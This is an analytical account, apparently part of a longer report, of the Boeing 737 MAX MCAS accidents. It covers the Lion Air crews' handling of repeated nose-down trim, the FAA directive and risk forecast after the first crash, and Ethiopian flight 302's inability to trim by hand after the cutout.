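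The captain noticed that the stabilizer moved nose-down by itself a few seconds after the first officer stopped trimming. After three such movements, the first officer said that the column was too heavy to hold back. The captain judged this to be a runaway stabilizer, even though the trim came in bursts, and set the cutout switches to CUTOUT. The recorder shows the trim stopping at 14:28:08. A few minutes later, while the crew worked through the checklists, the captain reconnected the trim motor. The nose-down trim returned almost at once, so he cut the power again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

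The captain had now done what Boeing expected, but he had needed help and had taken minutes rather than the seconds Boeing had allowed. KNKT thinks the talk with the engineer before departure may have helped the crew identify the problem. The third pilot was the first to warn of the dive, and the captain later asked him to monitor the flight path, listen to the controllers, check that nobody skipped a checklist item and calculate landing figures.

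The stick shaker ran for about 96 minutes, until the aircraft landed in Jakarta at 15:56. The captain recalled that the noise made it hard to communicate, and he described a sense of panic and mental pressure. The third pilot had asked about returning to Denpasar. But the crew performed three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, ALT DISAGREE and a runaway stabilizer, and none included an instruction to land at the nearest suitable airport. The captain took this as a reason to continue. KNKT called the decision highly unusual. Boeing had records of 27 cases since 2001 in which the stick shaker activated on a 737 during or shortly after take-off. Eighteen crews turned back, three diverted, and only five, including this one, went on to their destination.

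### What the defect log left out

After parking, the captain entered three faults in the aircraft's maintenance log: IAS DISAGREE, ALT DISAGREE and the FEEL DIFF PRESS light, which concerns the system that gives the control column its artificial resistance. He left out the stick shaker because he believed the other faults had caused it. He also did not record the runaway stabilizer, or that the crew had used the cutout switches and trimmed by hand for most of the flight.

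KNKT attributes the gaps in the captain's entry to his incomplete understanding of how the symptoms were connected. It found that the entry did not meet the rules, which required him to record all known or suspected defects. However, Lion Air's operations manual did not specifically require pilots to report using a guarded switch in flight. The crew also returned the cutout switches to NORMAL after landing, which removed the one visible sign that they had used them.

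The captain came closer to describing the fault in a separate electronic report to the airline's safety department. He wrote that the Speed Trim System was "running to the wrong direction" and suspected that the difference in airspeeds was the cause. His manuals didn't mention MCAS, so the Speed Trim System was the only name he had for automatic trim during manual flight. But this report also omitted the stick shaker and the cutout. The safety department acknowledged it at about 8:30 the next morning, local time, two hours after the aircraft crashed. The captain had also sent the text to the duty management pilot, who was in Saudi Arabia and considered the problem an everyday defect. KNKT considered that the flight met the definition of a serious incident, which Indonesian law required it to investigate.

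The captain also told the engineer in Jakarta about the problems in person, but did not mention the stick shaker. The engineer checked the aircraft's onboard fault record but did not log what it showed. The engineer then flushed the lines that supply air pressure to the captain's instruments, cleaned an electrical connector, ran tests that passed, and released the aircraft at 2:30 a.m. local time. The troubleshooting procedures for the two disagree alerts called for a visual inspection of the angle-of-attack sensors but no check of their readings. The procedure for AOA DISAGREE included that check, but the alert did not work on this aircraft.

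The captain logged that the airspeeds and altitudes had disagreed, but not that the stick shaker had run from take-off to landing, that the stabilizer had repeatedly moved by itself, or that the cutout switches had stopped it. The next crew therefore could not have learned the remedy from the log. They may not have known even about the faults that the captain did record. The voice recorder covers their preparations, and KNKT found no discussion of the earlier problems on it, although the crew may have read the log without discussing it.

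### Flight 610: the record

The captain of flight 610 was 31 and had 6,028 flying hours, including 5,176 on the 737. The first officer was 41 and had 5,174 hours, including 4,286 on the 737. They had flown together twice before. The captain said he had flu, and the first officer said the airline had called him at 4 a.m. about a change to his schedule.

The captain flew the aircraft, and the first officer handled the radio and the checklists. The recorder stopped a little over 11 minutes after the aircraft left the ground, though the Los Angeles Times (2019) put the crash 13 minutes after take-off. The table below follows KNKT's chronology until the first officer took control. Trim positions are in units, and a lower figure means the stabilizer is set further nose-down.

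| Time (UTC) | Alerts, crew and controllers | Trim |
|---|---|---|
| 23:20:35 | Stick shaker starts as the nose wheel lifts off | |
| 23:20:44 | First officer reports IAS DISAGREE, then asks whether to return; captain does not answer | |
| 23:21:12 | First officer reports ALT DISAGREE | |
| 23:21:28 | First officer asks the controller for the aircraft's altitude; the answer is 900 feet | |
| 23:21:37 | Captain calls for the unreliable airspeed memory items; first officer does not respond | |
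| 23:21:52 | First officer asks for a place to hold and reports a flight control problem | |
| 23:22:14 | Captain asks first officer to take control; the answer is "standby" | |
| 23:22:33 | Flaps reach fully up | Automatic trim for 10 s: 6.1 to 3.8 |
| 23:22:44 | Captain has called for flaps 1; aircraft loses about 600 feet | Captain trims for 5 s: up to 4.7 |
| 23:22:54 | Flaps at 1 | Automatic trim for 8 s |
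| 23:23:00 | "Airspeed low" warning; controller gives a ground speed of 322 knots; crew select flaps 5 | Captain trims for 5 s: up to 4.8 |
| 23:23:09 | Captain calls for memory items again; first officer asks which ones | Automatic trim in bursts of 1–2 s |
| 23:24:31 | First officer cannot find the Airspeed Unreliable checklist | |
| 23:24:57 | Controller: turn to heading 350; flaps moving from 5 to 1 | |
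| 23:25:17 | First officer finds the checklist; flaps moving from 1 to fully up | |
| 23:25:27 | Flaps reach fully up | MCAS for 2 s; captain for 6 s: 6.19 |
| 23:25:40 | First officer reads the checklist aloud | MCAS for 6 s: 4.67; captain for 8 s: 6.27 |
| 23:26:32–23:27:28 | Controller: headings 050, 070, 090, then 070 again; first officer is reading and misses a call | MCAS repeats; captain trims it out each time |
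| 23:28:18 | Captain asks a flight attendant to fetch the engineer travelling on board | |
| 23:28:43 | Controller: heading 050 | |
| 23:29:37 | Controller asks whether the aircraft is descending; first officer reports a flight control problem | MCAS for 4 s; captain for 7 s: 5.6 |
| 23:30:02 | New controller: heading 070, prepare to land | |
| 23:30:38 | | MCAS for 5 s; captain for 3 s: 4.8 |
| 23:30:48 | Captain asks first officer to take control; he confirms six seconds later | First officer trims for 3 s: 5.4 |

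### The trim arithmetic

From 23:25:27, when the flaps were fully up for the second time, the captain faced 21 MCAS activations in a little over five minutes, about one every 15 seconds. By KNKT's timings, which are to the nearest second, MCAS trimmed nose-down for a total of about 96 seconds and the captain trimmed nose-up for about two minutes, so the stabilizer was moving for roughly two-thirds of the period. His corrections still mostly returned it to between 5 and 6 units, and KNKT found that he could control the altitude while he kept it above 5.

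His switch moved the stabilizer more slowly than MCAS did. At 23:25:46 he trimmed for eight seconds to raise it 1.6 units, from 4.67 to 6.27, which is 0.2 units a second. MCAS moved it at 0.27 units a second. At those rates, a pilot had to hold the switch about a third longer than the MCAS activation had lasted to return the stabilizer to where it had started.

The first officer's corrections after the handover were much shorter:

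| Time (UTC) | MCAS, nose-down | First officer, nose-up | Trim afterwards | Column force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | 8 s | | 3.4 | |
| 23:31:08 | | 1 s | 3.5 | |
| 23:31:15 | 3 s | 1 s | 2.9 | 65 lb |
| 23:31:19 | | 4 s | 3.4 | |
| 23:31:27 | 8 s | | 1.3 | 82 lb |
| 23:31:36 | | 2 s | 1.3 | |
| 23:31:43 | 4 s | | 0.3 | 93 lb |

In 47 seconds, MCAS trimmed nose down for 23 seconds and the first officer trimmed nose up for eight. At 0.27 units a second, MCAS alone would have lowered the stabilizer setting by about 6.2 units. The setting fell by 5.1 units, from 5.4 to 0.3, so the first officer had recovered only about one unit. The force on his column passed the 75-pound certification limit for two hands before the last MCAS activation in this period. It peaked at 93 pounds according to KNKT's chronology, or 103 according to its analysis, and at either figure pulling on the column could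 no longer hold the aircraft up.

The rapid descent began when the trim was at about 1.5 units. The captain was on the radio, asking the controller to keep other aircraft 3,000 feet above and below them. The first officer told the captain twice that the aircraft was flying down, and the captain answered, "it's ok". Ten seconds later the aircraft was losing more than 10,000 feet a minute. The recording stopped at 23:31:54, during the 26th MCAS activation since the flaps had come up for the second time.

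### Where nine minutes went

The crew of flight 610 had nine minutes and 21 seconds between the first automatic trim and the end of the recording, about two and a half times as long as the crew of flight 043 took to recognise the fault. Lack of time therefore cannot explain why the flight 610 crew never used the cutout switches.

The search for a checklist took up the first two minutes and 44 seconds. The captain had asked for the memory items before MCAS activated, but the first officer did not perform them and at first did not know which ones he meant. The first officer began to read the checklist three minutes and 40 seconds after that first request, the same amount of time the earlier crew took to diagnose a runaway stabilizer.

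During the search, the crew unknowingly stopped MCAS by extending the flaps. MCAS could act only with the flaps fully up, so it was inactive for more than two minutes after the captain called for flaps 1 and then flaps 5. Some short bursts of nose-down trim continued, presumably from the Speed Trim System, so the pilots had no clear sign that extending the flaps had helped. The flaps then came up again, with no discussion on the voice recorder, and MCAS resumed. In December 2018, investigators flew a version of this flight in Boeing's engineering simulator with crews instructed to leave the flaps at the take-off setting. These crews completed the airspeed and altitude checklists and returned to Jakarta without significant difficulty. The crew of flight 610 had no such instructions, and their manuals did not mention that the flap setting mattered.

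For the next five and a half minutes, the first officer worked through the Airspeed Unreliable checklist. It was a reasonable choice, since the shaker and the disagree alerts had come first, but it addressed the wrong part of the problem, and nothing he read aloud concerned the cutout switches. The checklist also could not show which airspeed was right. One step required the crew to compare the indicators once the aircraft was "in trim and stabilized", but MCAS kept the aircraft from reaching that state. The checklist treated an airspeed as unreliable if it differed from the expected figure by more than 20 knots, and the two pilots' airspeeds were only about 15 knots apart. Nineteen seconds before the captain handed over control, the first officer was still working out the aircraft's weight to find the expected speed.

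The controllers took up more of the crew's attention, giving eight heading instructions by KNKT's count after the first report of a flight control problem. The controllers' procedures listed instrument malfunctions as possible emergencies but not flight control problems, and the crew never made an urgency or distress call, which would have given them priority. The captain of flight 043 had made such a call about two minutes before he used the cutout switches, and his controller had let him fly straight ahead. The flight 610 crew also asked the controllers for their altitude and speed, but the radar showed the altitude that the aircraft itself was transmitting, so the answer could not independently confirm their instrument readings.

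The captain's successful corrections hid the fault. A classic stabilizer runaway gets steadily worse until someone acts. But each time the captain pressed a switch, the column grew lighter and the aircraft became manageable again, which removed the evidence that something was driving the stabilizer. He had little chance to see a pattern while his own corrections made up half of it.

The captain's corrections on flight 610 also hid the problem from the first officer, who was looking at a handbook. As long as the captain trimmed well enough, the aircraft stayed near 5,000 feet and nothing forced the first officer to look up. On flight 043, the first officer held the column instead, felt the force and complained about it, while the captain was free to watch the stabilizer move. The captain of flight 610 had tried to hand over control at 23:22:14, 19 seconds before the first automatic trim, but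 the first officer had asked him to wait.

### How KNKT judged the crews

KNKT states that it does not assign blame, and it treats the crews' performance as one part of a longer chain of events. The investigation listed nine contributing factors, according to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019). KNKT still criticizes the pilots in detail, addressing their workload, training and teamwork.

KNKT thought the flight 610 crew's workload was high but should have been manageable until the flaps came up and MCAS activated. After that, it saw typical signs of overload in the captain. He gave short answers, had difficulty holding his assigned heading and altitude, and did not call out when to move the flaps. His display made things harder because, by 23:23:08, the markings for the lowest and highest safe speeds had merged and it no longer showed any safe speed.

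The December 2018 simulator sessions support this account. Participants from KNKT, the NTSB, the FAA, Boeing, Lion Air and the Indonesian regulator found that repeated MCAS activations demanded more and more attention, that the re-created radio calls distracted them, and that the airspeed checklist was hard to get through. After two full activations without any corrective trim, one participant called the column "too heavy". They could still control the aircraft if they kept countering MCAS with the thumb switches, and the runaway stabilizer procedure solved the problem. But their difficulties are better evidence than their successes, because they knew in advance what would happen.

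KNKT linked both pilots' performance to their training records. The captain had passed all his checks, with remarks in 2017 and 2018 about teamwork and communication. Examiners had repeatedly noted weaknesses in the first officer's aircraft handling and situational awareness. In 2014 one recorded that he had failed to identify an emergency checklist, and in 2016 another noted that he had difficulty controlling the aircraft manually. Lion Air responded to such remarks with extra briefings or rehearsals. Because the remarks recurred, KNKT concluded that these measures had not worked. It also found that the training for pilots moving from the NG to the MAX did not review the runaway stabilizer procedure.

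The two pilots did not have a shared understanding of what was wrong. According to KNKT, the captain never divided up the tasks aloud or said clearly whether he planned to hold or to troubleshoot, and he did not check whether the first officer had performed the memory items. Lion Air's manual gave the radio to the pilot flying in an emergency, but the first officer kept it while also searching for and reading the checklist. Giving the radio to the captain might only have overloaded him instead, since he was already trimming every 15 seconds.

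The most damaging failure to communicate came at the handover, when the captain did not tell the first officer that he had been trimming against repeated nose-down movements. KNKT could not establish why. He may not have realised how much he was trimming, he may have been too busy to mention it, or he may have assumed that any pilot would trim a heavy column. Lion Air's procedure required only the words "you have control" and "I have control", not a description of how the aircraft was handling.

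KNKT inferred from the difference between the two pilots' corrections that the captain's training or experience had taught him to keep trimming and that the first officer's had not. The records make this plausible, but the captain's first reaction had also been incomplete. He pulled back within two seconds but did not use the trim switch until MCAS had run for ten. He then restored 0.9 of the 2.3 units of trim he had lost, and the crew extended the flaps before the shortfall could grow. He had therefore already practised the correction when MCAS began activating repeatedly. The first officer had been flying for only six seconds when he faced his first activation, with no warning beforehand and no pause afterwards.

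The first officer of flight 043 had also trimmed too little to keep the nose from dropping, even though that crew was using the reliable display and the captain was telling the first officer to trim. KNKT found that neither crew consistently trimmed out the column forces, which Boeing had assumed pilots would do. All three pilots who had to counter MCAS on this aircraft corrected too little at first. People later disputed whether the first crew's survival shows that the second crew could have coped.

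## What pilots were told after the first crash, November 2018 to March 2019

Boeing and the FAA began working on new MCAS software in November 2018, according to KNKT. Meanwhile, the MAX kept flying with the old software, and written notices to pilots were the main protection against another false activation. Crews could learn from these notices that a bad sensor could drive the stabilizer nose-down in repeated bursts and that the cutout switches would stop it, which the crew of flight 610 had not known.

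### Boeing's bulletin and the FAA's directive

On 6 November, eight days after the crash, Boeing issued bulletin TBC-19 as an addition to the MAX's flight crew operations manual. Boeing said it was meant to emphasise the existing runaway stabilizer checklist, and it contained no new procedure. In passages quoted by the House Transportation Committee, Boeing explained that a false angle-of-attack reading could make "the pitch trim system" run the stabilizer nose-down for up to ten seconds at a time. Pilots could stop and reverse the movement with the electric trim switches, but it might start again five seconds after they let go. This would repeat until the crew moved both cutout switches to CUTOUT.

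This described MCAS fairly exactly but did not name it. A pilot who remembered it would know that trim could be a runaway even if it stopped and started, and that the thumb switches would stop it only temporarily.

Boeing also listed nine signs that could accompany a false reading. They included the stick shaker, a growing nose-down force on the column, IAS DISAGREE, ALT DISAGREE, and an autopilot that disconnected or would not engage. Boeing listed AOA DISAGREE too, but only "if the AOA indicator option is installed". A careful reader could infer that the alert might never appear on an aircraft without that option, but Boeing did not explain that the alert was supposed to work on every MAX.

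The FAA followed on 7 November with emergency airworthiness directive 2018-23-51, a binding order to correct an unsafe condition. The FAA warned that one falsely high reading could lead to repeated nose-down trim, a large loss of altitude and "possible impact with terrain". It ordered a change to the flight manual that required crews to carry out the runaway stabilizer procedure if the stabilizer moved without a command and one of the listed signs was present. The list was almost identical to Boeing's. The FAA did not mention MCAS or the Lion Air crash.

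Indonesia's regulator issued a matching directive the next day. Regulators elsewhere, including Ethiopia's, also ordered airlines to give pilots Boeing's instructions but did not require formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

### What the notices left out

The notices did not give the order in which the signs would appear. On flight 610 the stick shaker started at lift-off, but MCAS could not act until the flaps were fully up, almost two minutes later. Until then, a crew would have several of the listed signs but no unwanted trim, so the instruction to use the runaway stabilizer procedure would not yet apply. They would most likely start the Airspeed Unreliable checklist, as the flight 610 crew did. Neither Boeing nor the FAA explained how to tell a failed angle-of-attack vane from an ordinary airspeed fault, or when to switch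 from one checklist to the other.

The notices also didn't mention that leaving the flaps at the take-off setting would keep MCAS from activating.

The instructions also did not warn that the trim wheel might be too stiff to turn by hand at high speed. According to Aviation Week's summary, they told pilots to counter the nose-down trim with the thumb switches and then, if necessary, disconnect the motor and use the wheel. Pilots who fully countered the trim before disconnecting the motor would have had little left to correct by hand. But if they disconnected it too early, they would have discovered the problem only when they tried to turn the wheel.

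The House Transportation Committee also criticises Boeing for not telling pilots that they might face many alerts at once. This is slightly unfair, since Boeing wrote that a false reading could cause "some or all" of the signs it listed. But the list did not convey how hard it is to think while they are happening. The committee cites a 2016 dissertation by Michael Gillen at the University of North Dakota, which concluded that pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to regain their full cognitive abilities after a startling event. MCAS could move the stabilizer from level trim to its stop in under 25 seconds if it activated twice with almost no correction in between.

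Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, considered the directive clearly insufficient. She told the committee that the long list of problems it described did not help pilots diagnose an MCAS failure, because the signs differed so much from those of an ordinary runaway stabilizer. Her more important criticism was that the FAA had not required training in identifying the fault or carrying out the procedure, so pilots had only a written description of signs they would feel and hear.

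### Why the FAA did not name MCAS

The FAA's engineers had mentioned MCAS in a draft of the directive, but the agency removed the reference before publication. Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA in August 2019, later wrote to the House Transportation Committee that the agency did this because the role of MCAS in the accident was still unclear and a name that appeared nowhere in the pilots' manuals might confuse them in an emergency. The FAA wanted crews to concentrate on recognising a runaway stabilizer instead of trying to "troubleshoot MCAS".

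Pilots would read the directive on the ground, where they had time to learn about MCAS, though there was some sense in leaving it out because a crew fighting for control has no time to analyse software. The name was unfamiliar only because Boeing had asked the FAA to leave it out of the manuals and the FAA had agreed. KNKT believed that knowing about MCAS would have improved a crew's chances of coping with repeated activations.

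Boeing identified MCAS by name three days after the directive, in a message to its regional staff and to airlines that flew the 737 NG or the MAX. Boeing explained that many of these airlines had asked for the same information. The message described the conditions that activated MCAS and how fast and how far it moved the stabilizer, and said that it could activate repeatedly. Its subject line was "Multi-Modal Stall Warning and Pitch Augmentation Operation", and it did not mention Lion Air. Whether a pilot saw the message depended on the airline. By 12 November the press was reporting that Boeing had not told pilots about the system.

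On 27 November, Boeing officials met the Allied Pilots Association, the union for American Airlines pilots, which recorded the meeting. One official argued that the procedure was the same whatever had caused the stabilizer runaway. A union official replied that the Lion Air pilots "didn't even know the damn system was on the airplane". The Boeing officials also denied that a single failure could defeat MCAS, arguing that "the function and trained pilot are part of the system". The original hazard rating had depended on the same idea. Boeing also wanted to keep training to a minimum, and in January 2019 it proposed Level A, the lowest level, for training on MCAS.

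### The FAA's forecast of further crashes

On 3 December 2018 the FAA completed a calculation of how dangerous the unchanged software was. It used its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), which the National Academies' *Overview of TARAM* describes as a way of putting a number on the risk when a safety problem appears in aircraft already in service. The inputs in the FAA's *TARAM Handbook* include the number of aircraft, the time, how often the fault occurs, the conditional probability that it leads to an accident, the number of people exposed and the share of them who would die. In simplified form:

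expected crashes = N × T × F × P

N is the number of aircraft, T is the number of years each one flies, F is the number of false MCAS activations per aircraft per year, and P is the probability that the crew fails to stop one.

The FAA assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft and set P at 0.01, meaning that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. According to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*, the FAA forecast 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not correct the software. The newspaper puts that life at 30 to 40 years, and the House Transportation Committee at 30. Over 30 years, that is about one fatal crash every two years, even with the directive in force.

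The published figures are enough to calculate F. If one false activation in 100 causes a crash, then 15.4 crashes require 1,540 false activations. Spread over 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years each, that is about one per aircraft every 94 years, but about one a week across the whole fleet. The FAA's figures therefore implied that crews would face this fault about once a week for 30 years and would almost always prevent a crash.

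The same rates give a much smaller risk for the months before the software fix, which the FAA expected by July 2019. The worldwide fleet had grown to 387 aircraft by March 2019. If that many had flown for the eight months from December to July, about three crews would have faced the fault. With P at 0.01, the expected number of crashes in that period is 0.03, or a chance of roughly one in 36. The table shows how this risk changes with P.

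| Share of crews that fail to stop the fault | Crashes over 30 years | Expected crashes, December 2018 to July 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 15.4 | 0.03 |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 1.4 |

There was little evidence for the figure of one in 100. Two crews had met the fault in airline service, and one of them had crashed. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, and neither crew had read the notices, so the true failure rate after November could well have been lower than one in two. But the forecast could not show how much lower, because the FAA had assumed the effect of the notices.

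Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, put the assumption more strictly. He told a hearing that the FAA had expected 99 crews in 100 to comply with the directive and react successfully within ten seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). The crew of flight 043 landed safely but took minutes to recognise the runaway, so they failed by that standard. The FAA may also have chosen its figure without knowing about Boeing's slow simulator run of 2012, the most relevant test result.

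### Why the aircraft kept flying

The FAA presented the forecast to its Corrective Action Review Board in Seattle on 11 December and did not ground the MAX. According to The Columbian, the FAA must issue at least an airworthiness directive when the crash risk reaches 0.02. The risk was far above that level, but the FAA had already issued a directive. Boeing later told FlightGlobal that the board considered the directive and Boeing's guidance sufficient until the software changed, and that Boeing's TARAM analysis agreed with the FAA's conclusions. Dickson said the FAA had used the calculation to decide how quickly Boeing had to fix MCAS. Aerospace America reports that at a hearing in December 2019 he defended the response to the first crash as "immediate aggressive action".

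On this reasoning, the long-term forecast justified changing the design, and the notices were adequate protection in the meantime. Regulators often have to work this way, because grounding every aircraft type with a known fault would leave few flying. But in this case the protection depended on pilots responding the way Boeing had expected before the first crash, and the FAA had no new evidence that they would.

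Dickson also told the hearing that the FAA had not known the root cause of the accident at the time. But in written answers to the House Transportation Committee, he said the FAA knew after the crash that a faulty sensor had led MCAS to trim the nose down, and that when it issued the directive it had already decided that the permanent remedy was a design change.

Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, told the committee's staff that he did not know the details of the forecast. When asked whether the agency had been relying on pilots to prevent a catastrophe while the changes were pending, he answered that "pilots are part of the system". In February 2019, he and other FAA officials had described the Lion Air crash to DeFazio as a "one-off". Boeing had told the American Airlines pilots that the fix might take about six weeks, but by then that time had already passed. Boeing delivered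 nearly 150 more MAX aircraft between the two crashes.

### What reached Ethiopian Airlines' pilots

Ethiopian Airlines sent the instructions to its pilots through Logipad, an application for distributing flight documents. The BEA, the French accident investigation body, took part in the investigation of flight 302. In comments quoted by Aviation Week, it objected that Logipad gave the airline no way to ensure that crews "had read and correctly understood this information".

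Simulator practice would have been a better check. Indonesia's regulator evaluated the directive in a MAX simulator in Singapore on 21 and 22 November 2018, though KNKT lists the session without giving a result. In December, investigators flew repeated MCAS activations in Boeing's engineering simulator. The instructions that airlines passed on to ordinary crews came without any such practice.

In its December 2022 final report on flight 302, the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (EAIB) faulted the lack of MCAS documentation for flight crews. The NTSB (2023) called this finding misleading because Boeing had given the information to every MAX operator four months before the crash.

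The NTSB is right about the operators, since Boeing sent its message naming MCAS on 10 November 2018, four months before the flight 302 crash. But operators are airlines, and the EAIB's complaint was about the information flight crews had. Boeing's bulletin and the FAA's directive, both written for pilots, described the unwanted trim without naming MCAS or explaining when it could act. The EAIB's finding is a fair criticism of those documents but a weaker explanation of the crash, because Aviation Week reports that the EAIB itself concluded that the flight 302 pilots knew of Boeing's instructions. If so, they had more information than either Lion Air crew, but they had never practised using it against this fault.

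## Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, March 2019

The crew of flight 302 cut the power to the stabilizer motor 38 seconds after MCAS first moved the stabilizer. The Lion Air crew that survived the same kind of fault had taken three minutes and 40 seconds to recognise it. Flight 302 still crashed, about three minutes after the cutout. Unlike the Lion Air crew, its pilots could not trim by hand after using the cutout switches.

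The EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) is the fullest account of the flight and combines the flight data, the voice recording and the radar record. The NTSB and the BEA agree that MCAS contributed to the crash, but they object to the report's account of the failed sensor and to what it left out about the crew.

The captain was 29 and had 8,122 flying hours, 103 of them on the MAX. His training for the change from the NG to the MAX was computer-based, and his last simulator check was four weeks before the Lion Air crash. The first officer was 25 and had 361 flying hours.

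### From lift-off to flaps up

The aircraft left Addis Ababa at 05:38 UTC (08:38 local time). Just after lift-off, the left angle-of-attack reading rose to 74.5 degrees within about a second, while the right one stayed near 15. The captain's stick shaker started and ran almost until the end of the flight. His displayed airspeed and altitude fell below the true values, and about four seconds later an anti-ice caution came on because the heater in the left angle-of-attack vane had lost power.

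The left and right altitude readings soon differed by about 400 feet, and the airspeed readings later differed by 21 knots. Both differences were large enough to trigger a disagree alert, but neither pilot mentioned one on the voice recording. The AOA DISAGREE alert could not appear because Ethiopian Airlines had not bought the optional angle-of-attack indicator.

The captain tried twice to engage the autopilot, heard the disconnect warning each time, and asked what was going on. His third attempt succeeded at 05:39:23, about 1,000 feet above the ground. This protected the aircraft temporarily because MCAS could not act with the autopilot on.

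The bad vane then caused the autopilot to disconnect. The left stall-warning computer used the false angle to calculate a minimum speed higher than the aircraft's actual speed, so the autopilot lowered the nose to accelerate. It also trimmed the stabilizer from 5.6 to 4.6 units. The aircraft stopped climbing and began to sink, which caused the autopilot to disconnect automatically at 05:39:56. Eleven seconds earlier the captain had called for the flaps to come up, and they finished retracting at about 05:40:00. MCAS had been inactive because the autopilot was on and the flaps were extended, and both conditions ended within about four seconds of each other.

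### Thirty-eight seconds to the cutout

The table follows the EAIB's chronology from that point. The airspeeds are from the first officer's side, which had the working vane. The lowest trim setting, 0.4 units, comes from The Seattle Times.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Trim (units) | Airspeed (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 05:40:00 | MCAS trims nose-down for 9 s | 4.6 to 2.1 | 267 |
| 05:40:14 | Captain trims nose-up for about 2 s | up to 2.3 | |
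| 05:40:22 | MCAS trims nose-down for about 7 s | down to 0.4 | |
| 05:40:28 | Captain trims nose-up for 9 s | up to 2.3 | |
| 05:40:38 | Crew most likely set the switches to CUTOUT | 2.3 | 332 |
| 05:40:43 | MCAS command; stabilizer does not move | 2.3 | |
| 05:41:21 | Overspeed warning starts | | 340 |
| 05:41:49 | First officer tries the trim wheel | | 360–375 |
| 05:43:11 | Two brief nose-up inputs by electric trim | 2.3 | 367 |
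| 05:43:21 | MCAS trims nose-down for about 5 s | 2.3 to 1.0 | |
| 05:43:44 | Recording stops | | 500 |

During the first MCAS activation, the captain was pulling on the column with about 90 pounds of force while the first officer told the controller that they could not follow their departure route. The captain then trimmed for two seconds and recovered only 0.2 of the 2.5 units of trim he had lost. Both Lion Air crews had also corrected too little at first.

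When MCAS activated again, the ground proximity system repeatedly sounded "don't sink". The captain pressed his trim switch and told the first officer to trim with him. Using both pilots' switches could not have moved the stabilizer faster, since they ran the same motor. The captain's input stopped MCAS about two seconds early and continued for nine seconds.

The first officer then twice suggested the cutout switches, and the captain told him to go ahead. In the narrative of the EAIB report, the captain says "cut it" several seconds earlier, but those words do not appear in the report's transcript. According to the transcript, the first officer, who was much less experienced, was the first to propose the remedy.

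The flight recorder does not store the position of the cutout switches, so EAIB inferred it from other data. At 05:40:43 the recorder shows an MCAS nose-down command but no stabilizer movement, which means at least one switch was in CUTOUT. The Seattle Times puts the interval at 35 seconds because it counts to the first officer's call instead of to when the switches probably moved.

In those 38 seconds, MCAS took away about 4.4 units of trim and the captain restored about 2.1. His last correction had moved the stabilizer at roughly 0.2 units a second. At that rate, another 11 or 12 seconds on the switch would have returned it to 4.6 units, where it had been before MCAS acted. He would probably have needed less time, since an aircraft flying faster needs a lower trim setting to balance. MCAS could not have interfered while he kept pressing the switch.

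EAIB notes that the captain stopped trimming after the ground proximity alerts ended. He may have taken this to mean that he had trimmed enough. But the first officer had proposed the cutout while the captain was still trimming, so the decision to use it may have ended the correction too soon. The recordings don't show which explanation is right. In either case, the crew used both of the right controls, but used the cutout about ten seconds too early. Only the checklist's closing note suggested trimming out the forces first.

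### Why the pilots could not trim by hand

The cutout stopped MCAS, and over the next two and a half minutes the aircraft climbed from 1,500 to 6,200 feet above the airport. But the stabilizer was stuck at 2.3 units, and the pilots had to pull with an average of 94 pounds of force to hold the nose up, well above the 75-pound certification limit. The nose rose when both pulled but fell when only one did, and at times the aircraft descended at 2,500 feet a minute.

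In a passage quoted by AirInsight, EAIB called these forces "physically unmanageable" for the two pilots. That description is too strong for the period after the cutout, because the aircraft climbed during that time. Together the pilots could keep it flying, but they could not rest, and neither could easily do anything else.

At 05:41:46 the captain asked whether the trim was working. The first officer replied that it was not, since the cutout had disabled the thumb switches too, and offered to try it by hand. A click on the recording sounds like the handle of the trim wheel folding out. About five seconds later the first officer said it was not working. The flight recorder measured the force on the control columns but not on the trim wheel, so it is unclear whether the wheel was stuck or just too heavy to turn fast enough to help.

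Even if the trim wheel had been easy to turn, moving the stabilizer back would have taken some time. The EAIB gives about 15 turns of the wheel per unit of stabilizer movement, so going from 2.3 back to 4.6 units would have taken about 35 turns.

The wheel becomes heavy because of the way the tail is built. The stabilizer pivots near its rear, and a long screw called a jackscrew raises or lowers its front edge. Nose-down trim raises that edge, and a pilot who wants to trim nose-up has to lower it again:

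1. With the stabilizer set too far nose-down, the pilots pull on the column to stop the nose from dropping.
2. Their pull raises the elevators at the back of the stabilizer, and the air pushes that part of the tail down.
3. Because this force acts behind the pivot, it tends to push the front edge up.
4. The pilot at the wheel has to turn the jackscrew against this load to bring the front edge down.

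Pulling back on the control columns kept flight 302 in the air, but it also made the trim wheel harder to turn. If the pilots had relaxed their pull, the wheel would have been easier to turn, but the nose would have dropped. Both pilots had to pull on the columns for the aircraft to climb, yet one of them had to let go, at least partly, to turn the wheel.

Pilots of early 737s learned a way round this, sometimes called the roller coaster or yo-yo manoeuvre. They pulled the nose up to gain height. Then they eased off the column, which took the load off the jackscrew, and wound the wheel quickly while the nose fell. They repeated this until the aircraft was back in trim.

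The aircraft loses height each time the pilots use this manoeuvre, and the flight 302 crew had only 1,500 feet to spare when they cut power to the electric trim. They had more room later, but a pilot who did not know the technique would be unlikely to think of letting go of the column in an aircraft that was already tending to dive.

Boeing's manuals no longer described the manoeuvre when the MAX entered service. The MAX training manual warned that heavy air loads might require both pilots to turn the wheel, and said that in extreme cases a crew could relieve the load by bringing the aircraft closer to the speed at which it would be in trim. Clifford Law, a firm representing relatives of the victims, cites page 8.18 of this manual in its analysis of the crash.

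This advice would have been hard to apply on flight 302. An aircraft trimmed nose-down generally balances at a higher speed than one trimmed for level flight, so a crew following the advice literally might have let an aircraft that was already too fast speed up further. The advice also depended on both pilots being able to spare the effort to turn the wheel.

### Takeoff thrust and rising speed

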